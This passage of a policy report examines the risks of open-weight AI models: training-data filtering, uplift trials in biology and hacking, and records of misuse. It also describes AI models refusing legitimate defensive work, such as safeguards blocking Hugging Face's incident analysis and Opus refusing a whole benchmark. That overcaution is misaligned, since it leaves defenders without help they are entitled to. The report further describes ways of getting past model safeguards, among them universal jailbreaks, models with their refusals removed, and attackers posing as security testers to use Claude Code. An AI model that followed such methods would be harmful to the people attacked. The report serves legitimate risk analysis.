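Roland and colleagues measured what a model knows by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model does, and 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the special topics it was supposed to keep, and separately filtered models averaged 0.96.

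They then trained models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM kept and removed these subjects about as well as filtering, which needed five times as much computing to produce five versions. When only half of the training text was labelled by subject, GRAM did much better than filtering, with an average score of 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, against 0.85 for filtering. A filtered model learns virology from unlabelled virology text, whereas in GRAM much of that learning seems to end up in the virology module. This is useful because a real developer would inevitably miss some sensitive documents.

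A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge, because much of what helps it predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science. Roland and colleagues think this is why the separation grew clearer as they trained larger models, up to 5 billion weights.

A company offering hosted access could turn on the virology module only for vetted laboratories. Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could also delete sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights, but their tampering tests were much too gentle for that use. They fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and expect that a more determined attacker could partly restore the missing abilities. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

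### Biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much of the knowledge needed to work with a dangerous virus is of this kind. A model can learn to write essays, solve equations and program computers without reading specialist virology papers, so a developer can remove those papers without much harm to its main business.

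Hacking depends more on skills that customers want. A model that can find the cause of a crash in a large program can already do part of the work of finding a security flaw. Removing articles about attacks from its training data would still leave the ordinary code, technical manuals and bug reports that teach it to program.

OpenAI's tests support this view. Fine-tuned gpt-oss used its browser in only about a quarter of the hacking puzzles, and what it read helped it make progress just 4% of the time. The model seems to have lacked planning and persistence rather than facts. Developers are working hard to improve both because customers want agents that can finish long tasks.

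GLM-5.3's improvement at writing exploits suggests that specialist training still matters. A developer can leave that training out, but someone else with the weights could try to add it.

Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity in a module, but they used research papers about security and measured how well the model predicted similar text. A model could become worse at predicting such papers and still be able to break into a computer. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

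Biology has a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that filtering out a whole scientific field works better than filtering out a narrow topic within it. The safest filter may therefore also remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

### GLM-5.2's refusals

GLM-5.2 is a capable open-weight model that had weak refusals to begin with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it in 2026 alongside two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on TechCrunch's account of the evaluation, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind both closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark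 with it.

Other tests broadly support the finding on cyber capability. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular found that the model performed in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but was less reliable.

The refusal result is harder to interpret, because a model can have some safeguards and still agree to everything on a particular benchmark. The Next Web gives neither the number of tasks nor their wording, and test puzzles may not look harmful. In OpenAI's own cyber tests, the original gpt-oss never refused and o3 refused 0.7% of the time, even though OpenAI had trained both to turn down harmful requests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick into answering than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

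Opus's refusals also hinder defenders, who need to test their own systems. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't keep up with a ransomware group that can change its tactics within a week.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI staged the release of its next model, GLM-5.3, allowing two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls before publishing the weights. Two weeks is far too short to filter the training data and retrain a large model, so further fine-tuning could probably remove any protection that Z.AI added in that time.

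### What hosted safeguards still add

Closed models' safeguards also fail. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals on a wide range of requests. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have weakened closed models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell.

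Even so, an attacker using a hosted model has to keep sending requests to a company that can record them. Suppose an attack takes 367 attempts, as OpenAI estimated for its hacking puzzles, and the company's monitoring has a 1% chance of noticing each one. If those chances were independent, the company would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one attempt. Monitoring that misses one attempt will often miss similar ones, so the real figure would be lower.

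Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to return after the company closes an account. A developer can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

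Companies that host open-weight models can add some of these protections themselves. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could use it to screen every customer's requests.

### What researchers still lack

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The problems fall into five areas: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracking their use afterwards.

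Developers who filter their training data often don't report how much they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell whether a disappointing result, such as OpenAI's, is due to a weakness of filtering in general or of one company's filter. Casper and colleagues want developers to be open about their methods and tests as well as their weights.

Researchers also don't know how well filters work across languages, or for images and video. A filter that catches a dangerous document in English may miss a translation of it. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filtering than the small models in the experiments. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a very expensive training run.

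No one can reliably predict a model's abilities from its training data, either. Models sometimes combine information from several documents to infer facts that no single document states, so a model trained only on harmless text could still work out something dangerous. Developers therefore have to test the finished model, including versions they have deliberately tampered with, before they publish its weights.

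## Trials of whether AI access makes people more able to cause harm

A model can do well on a biology test and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. But a novice using o3 may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to follow a right one. To measure uplift, the increase in what people can do when they have AI, researchers have to give AI to some people and not to others, then compare what each group can do.

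### Six questions about a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. It assesses seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six of the studies incomplete. The release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 can illustrate the steps.

The first step is to name the threat, including the attacker's resources and method. For GLM-5.3, one threat is a criminal of modest skill who exploits known flaws that victims have not yet fixed. The threat from a spy agency looking for unknown flaws would need a separate analysis.

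The existing risk is what this criminal could do without GLM-5.3. Criminals already had free attack tools such as Metasploit, and programs that look for flaws by feeding software random input. They could also buy hosted access to stronger models or download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

The third step covers existing defences. Companies fix flaws, pay outsiders to report them, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. Suppliers of hosted models can also close accounts, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this works well, because defenders may also ask models to find flaws.

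In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open-weight model, and they considered the marginal risk low. The risk from GLM-5.3 is probably higher, because it built complete exploits on ExploitBench. K3 never did, although different organisations tested the two models. These results show what GLM-5.3 can do when testers use it, and none of the trials below gave it to ordinary users.

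The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond. They could install updates sooner, where their equipment allows it, and use AI themselves. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) found that 58 people doing defensive tasks raised fewer false alarms about phishing emails and missed fewer network intrusions when they had AI help.

Researchers should state their assumptions. The low estimate from 2024 assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Selected companies had Mythos Preview about five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, but most small organisations did not. GLM-5.3 therefore probably added some risk for organisations that are slow to update, but much less for those whose likely attackers were already skilled.

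The framework provides no way to weigh this risk against a release's benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also depends on evidence for the fourth step, where trials with people are most useful.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative biology trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

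Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved no dangerous pathogens. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

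The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three.

In the cell-growing task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 stages the researchers recorded.

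Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. AI users submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

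The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded the trial with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders commented on the design but did not control it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, which would have made it hard to drop an unwelcome result.

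### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so chance could easily have decided which group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial had just 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

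The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes the possibility that AI did not change the success rate or lowered it. Under their model, the probability that AI raised the success rate was about 86%.

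The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. It still suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that AI from mid-2025 was very unlikely to make novices five times as successful at an ordinary laboratory task.

### Other biology trials

AI appears to help novices much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Access to several models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Expert scores were available for four of the question sets. On three of these, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

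The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the models alone got 49% and novices with AI got 25%. Novices may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. If so, a model's benchmark score overstates what novices can do with it today, but they could get better at using it without any change to the model.

In one virus-design task, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and AI no longer helped. They suspect that much of AI's usual benefit came from finding the right literature, though refusals and an omission from the participants' instructions also affected this result.

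The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports a similar benefit for written work. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the AI group did, making success 3.4 times as likely.

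Transformer also quotes a finding from the institute's internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model. Without the number of participants or a comparison group's success rate, this finding doesn't show how much AI contributed, although it sounds more worrying than Hong's result.

Developers run their own trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The tests found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic paid for and judged these tests, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a result that made its product more expensive to protect.

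Anthropic has also tested biologists with doctorates. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that, on a virus-reconstruction exercise, they scored 1.97 times as high with access to the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Mythos Preview reports average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, although even the best plans were not fully workable. These exercises tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

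The other laboratory study was a small pilot at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished either way, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study provides little evidence about what novices could do alone.

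### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of hacking that the UK institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The researchers recruited 157 people with different levels of skill and gave half of them AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of several steps.

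Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than finish.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run commands, solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

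Sperisen and colleagues tested agents rather than running a second trial with people, so they did not measure how many novices could set up Claude Code and use it successfully. But an attacker who can install such an agent no longer needs to understand most of the steps or carry them out himself. The human trial was a reasonable guide to chatbots from 2025, but within months it was a poor guide to what a novice could do. The targets had no active defenders, so a real attack could fail where the simulated one succeeded.

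The agents used two closed models, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, later performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the UK institute's narrow hacking tasks, so it could probably solve many of RAND's challenges too.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in a competition run by Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, experienced teams using AI agents made large gains while less-skilled ones did worse. RAND's trial had hinted that novices gained more. The competition was much larger than that trial, with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. However, teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

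### Trials without safeguards

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the most relevant trials are those that gave participants a model with few safeguards.

| Trial | Comparison | Safeguards | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | AI and internet against internet | Safety classifiers off | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation paid |
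| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 and internet against internet | ChatGPT; the task was harmless | Los Alamos staff ran it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models against internet | On | Scale AI and SecureBio staff ran it |
| Aguirre and colleagues | AI tools against no AI | On | UK AISI commissioned RAND |

Hong's trial comes closest to the conditions of an open-weight release, because the separate programs that screen for dangerous requests were switched off. The models may still have been trained to refuse such requests.

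In RAND's trial, half of the AI users encountered refusals, and 40% of those users needed at least three more attempts to get an answer, so the result may understate what the same models could do without safeguards. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, possibly because some of the questions looked like ordinary science.

### Later models and more determined users

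Both laboratory trials used models that were available by August 2025. Anyone can now download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI rated about equal overall to GPT-5, one of the strongest models in Hong's trial. CAISI's comparison did not establish that the two models are equally useful in a laboratory.

Future systems may also need less from the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, describes how software that lets a model plan and use tools can make it more capable, and can even get it to give help it would otherwise refuse. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to systems connected to automated laboratory equipment.

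Neither laboratory trial included trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. Experts in neighbouring fields might gain the most, since they already have practical skills and AI could supply the specialist knowledge they lack. A determined novice might also do better than the participants in Hong's trial, who had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and agreed not to study at home.

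A real attacker would face other obstacles that reduce the effect of any uplift, such as obtaining the laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Although this is a judgement, it shows why a trial result can't be read directly as an increase in risk.

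### Rare successes among many users

A trial with a few hundred participants can't measure a very small chance of success, even though such a chance could matter when a model has millions of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that one million people have access to a model and one in 100,000 of them intends serious harm. That makes ten people. If access raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from

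10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one successful attack would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. This would be a very serious increase for an attack that could kill thousands of people, even though 99% of would-be attackers with AI would still fail.

A trial the size of Hong's would almost certainly miss a difference between success rates of 0.1% and 1%. There would be about a four in five chance of seeing at most one success in both groups combined. Researchers would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect the difference reliably, and eight weeks of laboratory work for each person would be extremely expensive. They can instead measure progress on the separate steps of a task, as Hong and colleagues did, but they would then have to estimate how often someone could complete all the steps together.

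## What downloads, sales and incident reports show

To find out what people have done with AI outside trials, researchers rely on download counts, traffic on services that sell access, and reports of misuse. Open-weight models have clearly spread very widely. Most recorded misuse involves closed models, but that may be partly because their suppliers can see what customers do, while nobody monitors privately run copies of open-weight models.

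### How far open-weight models have spread

An article in the National Law Review on the legal risks of choosing an AI supplier collects several of the main figures.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models | Over one billion | Whether anyone ran them; copies from other sources |
| Qwen's share of new derivative models on Hugging Face | About 40% | Whether anyone uses the derivatives; private versions |
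| Growth in DeepSeek downloads since January 2025 | Nearly 1,000% | The starting number |
| Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter, mid-2026 | About 61% | Use through other services or on private machines |

A download can lead to a great deal of use or none. A company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, so one company can add hundreds to the count. A student may download a model and never run it. But a single copy can serve thousands of people, and anyone can pass on a copy without adding to the count.

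Most derivatives are probably small adjustments or compressed copies. A few matter much more, but each still adds only one to the count. For example, the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think is based on Qwen, and Singapore moved its flagship model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base.

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many suppliers. Its customers can switch models easily, so cheap models probably do better there than in the wider market. Its figures leave out people who use the ChatGPT app. Counting tokens gives a lot of weight to agents that reread long files. Some Chinese models are closed, so the 61% doesn't measure open-weight use.

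These figures suggest that a very large number of copies would stay in use if a hub deleted a popular Qwen model. None of them measures misuse, since an attacker needs only one copy.

### Models that other people have altered

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that searching Hugging Face for "abliterated", a nickname for models whose refusals have been removed, returns more than 8,000 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports a wider count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, which found over 29,000 repositories in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. That is about 1% of the public models on Hugging Face.

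The number seems to be growing. Casper put it at about 7,000 in November 2025 (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*) and at 15,000 in an October 2026 interview (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). If he used the same search both times, the number roughly doubled in eleven months.

These are counts of listings, and several may hold the same altered model in different sizes. An uploader can also call a model uncensored without testing it. A search misses models on other sites and those with less obvious names. Some people who download these models presumably want to write violent fiction or test their own computers without constant refusals.

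Tech Against Terrorism also tested more than 130 models with requests that someone planning an attack might make, and three in five failed. Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones, but every model with its refusals removed failed. One of Meta's Llama models scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after its refusals were removed. The test measured whether a model gave the information, not whether a person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

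Child sexual abuse imagery is the best-documented harm from altered models. Casper calls openly shared models offenders' "tool of choice" for making it, because the models run offline on the offender's own device, where others have few chances to moderate them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports such material, found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. It confirmed 2,978 as criminal under UK law. The charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

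The charity's figures include material from any kind of AI model, and they depend partly on where its analysts look. But this harm is unusually easy to document because the image itself is illegal and offenders share it, so police and charities can find it without seeing the model run. Phishing emails and malware rarely show whether a model wrote them, or which one.

The imagery is strong evidence that individuals will alter models to commit serious crimes and share the altered versions. It is weaker evidence about cyber and biological attacks, because an attacker still has a lot to do after the model answers.

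### What criminals sell to each other

Criminals also sell AI tools, usually by subscription, and promise that the tools will write phishing emails or malware without refusing. Researchers at Indiana University studied 212 of these services and reported in 2024 that they had identified eight underlying models. Some sellers used open-weight models that rarely or never refused, while others passed their customers' requests to closed models, with added prompts to get around the safeguards. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that one newer tool relied on xAI's Grok, a closed model, and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

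Some resellers steal the access they sell. In December 2024 Microsoft took legal action against a group that had used credentials stolen from Microsoft customers to reach the company's hosted AI services. The group sold this access and told buyers how to generate images that Microsoft prohibits.

In 2023 one criminal AI tool cost about €60 a month and another about $200. Quality varied widely, and some sellers probably took the money and delivered nothing. It's hard to know how many people pay for these tools, because sellers hide their identities and have an incentive to exaggerate their sales.

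Buyers in the criminal market are mostly paying for convenience. Casper estimates that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most, and people can download altered models for free. As the free models improve, sellers will have less to offer. A shrinking market could therefore mean that customers have learned to run the models themselves.

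### Recorded attacks and plots

In November 2025, Anthropic published what is probably the most detailed public account of an AI-assisted intrusion campaign. It said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the work into small tasks and told the model they were doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

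Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because the requests went through its computers. Outside researchers complained that the company had not published the technical traces they would need to check its findings or look for the same attackers elsewhere.

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises several later cases. In May 2026 Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets at once with a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google was highly confident that AI had helped to develop the exploit. In June Anthropic reported growing use of models to write malware and steal passwords and data. In July OpenAI said it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police.

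The Google case matters most for the spread of dangerous capabilities because finding a new flaw and writing a reliable exploit for it has usually required rare skills. Fraudsters could already write convincing love letters without AI, though more slowly.

Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The phrase "could support" might also cover legitimate research, because vaccine researchers and attackers may ask many of the same questions. The disclosure doesn't establish that anyone came close to making a weapon.

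People planning attacks with bombs, guns or vehicles have also used chatbots. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism think tank in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. In one recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that he used AI in the planning. The number of plots doesn't show how many would have failed, or never started, without a chatbot.

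Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the armed group Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that they had used major frontier AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, operate captured weapons, and study failed attacks. Former members also said that AI had been important in learning to weaponise drones. Juelich notes that none of these cases has reached the level of the mass-casualty attacks AI safety experts warn about.

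*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The interviews fit that description so far, since the members used AI to get better at things the group already did.

News reports often present tests of models alongside these cases, although the testers intended no harm. Juelich cites a US government audit in November 2026 in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and obtained instructions for making weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot and got no reply. These tests show that determined users can get dangerous answers from both open-weight and closed models, but not how many people try.

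### Why closed models appear in most of the records

RUSI observes that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. This could mean that criminals prefer closed models, or that their misuse is much easier to detect.

Let *N* be the number of criminals using each kind of model and *d* the chance that someone detects and reports each one. The ratio of recorded cases is then

*R*_closed / *R*_open = (*N*_closed / *N*_open) × (*d*_closed / *d*_open)

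Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and 100 use private copies of open-weight models. If suppliers catch and report 20% of the first group, and police or security firms identify 2% of the second, closed models would account for 20 of the 22 recorded cases, or 91%, but only half of the misuse.

The detection rates in this example are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because that would require knowing how much misuse goes undetected.

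Suppliers also decide which cases of misuse to publish. A company may report a case to show that its monitoring works, or keep quiet about one that would embarrass it. When a supplier bans someone, that person may switch to an open-weight model. Recorded misuse of closed models would then fall, even if the person continued the same misuse.

Evidence from outside the suppliers, such as police examinations of suspects' computers or interviews by researchers, can help show whether criminals prefer commercial models or are just detected more often when they use them. In the Boko Haram interviews, former members also described the use of well-known frontier systems. Twenty-seven former members of one group can't represent criminals in general, but their choice makes sense because a popular chatbot works on a cheap phone, whereas a strong open-weight model needs expensive hardware or a host.

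Malware sometimes contains evidence of the model behind it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found a program that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on a victim's computer. The team linked the program to Russian military hackers. The program sent its requests to a service at Hugging Face, so a company could in principle have noticed them even though the model was open-weight. If the attackers had used a private server, the victim would have had less evidence to investigate.

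Closed models probably account for most misuse so far, since they have been stronger and easier to use, but by a smaller margin than the records suggest. That margin will matter less if criminals switch to open-weight models. RUSI's commentary urges British police and policymakers to prepare before criminals routinely use highly capable open-weight models for serious crime. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* accepts that some of the most disturbing incidents have involved agents using closed models, but argues that the government should review both kinds, because publishing the weights doesn't remove a developer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

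### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best recent example of open weights helping a defender. Its staff needed to reverse-engineer the attackers' code. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attempt to write an exploit and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

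Vetted access to a less restricted closed model, such as Anthropic's Mythos, would reduce the problem, but a company that has just discovered an intrusion can't wait for approval. A large technology company might avoid the delay by applying in advance, but a small hospital probably wouldn't.

On 24 July, shortly after the break-in, a group of companies published Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News counted more than 70 signatories, and a later version lists over 200, including Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It says open weights let many teams find and fix a model's flaws. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a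 single point of failure.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He agreed that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give customers more control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

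His main example is biology. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites the American effort to produce Covid vaccines as evidence.

Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories host open-weight models or sell the chips that run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open-weight ones. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by commercial interest, because it mostly sells access to closed models, though it has also published open-weight ones.

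Lawyers at the British firm Mishcon de Reya are more sceptical of Amodei's position in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). They find his concerns about cyberattacks credible but say that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities. They also point out that professionals use open models for authorised security tests and for data too sensitive to send to a supplier. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further and says the greater risk at present is that government restrictions will harm innovation and liberty.

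The point about sophisticated attackers is strong, but it covers only some of the danger. A release that gives a spy agency little new capability can still help less skilled criminals a great deal, as in Commey's model.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Consider the number of successful attacks in a year. If a release helps attackers enough to multiply that number by 1 + *a*, and better defences then stop a share *d* of the attacks, the release reduces successful attacks overall only if

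(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) < 1, or *d* > *a* / (1 + *a*)

If the release would raise the number of successful attacks by 10%, defenders have to stop about 9% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to keep the total from rising. They have to stop a third if the release would raise the number by half, and two-thirds if it would triple it.

It also matters how soon attackers and defenders benefit. Suppose a release immediately leads to 50% more successful attacks, while defenders need two years to put protections in place that stop half of all attacks. The first two years would then see as many extra attacks as normally succeed in one year. After that, the number would fall to 75% of what it would have been without the release, and it would take four more years to make up for the early losses. That trade-off may be acceptable for ransomware, but not for an engineered pandemic, where one early attack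 could kill more people than later protections would save.

Researchers could estimate both quantities for cyberattacks by setting up many copies of a simulated company network and giving the same open-weight model to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither. The defenders would have to include ordinary IT staff as well as experts, because many victims have no security team. Another group of defenders should have vetted access to a closed model. If vetted access would give defenders most of the protection that an open-weight model does, the letter's case for open weights is much weaker, though the Hugging Face episode suggests that such access sometimes comes too late.

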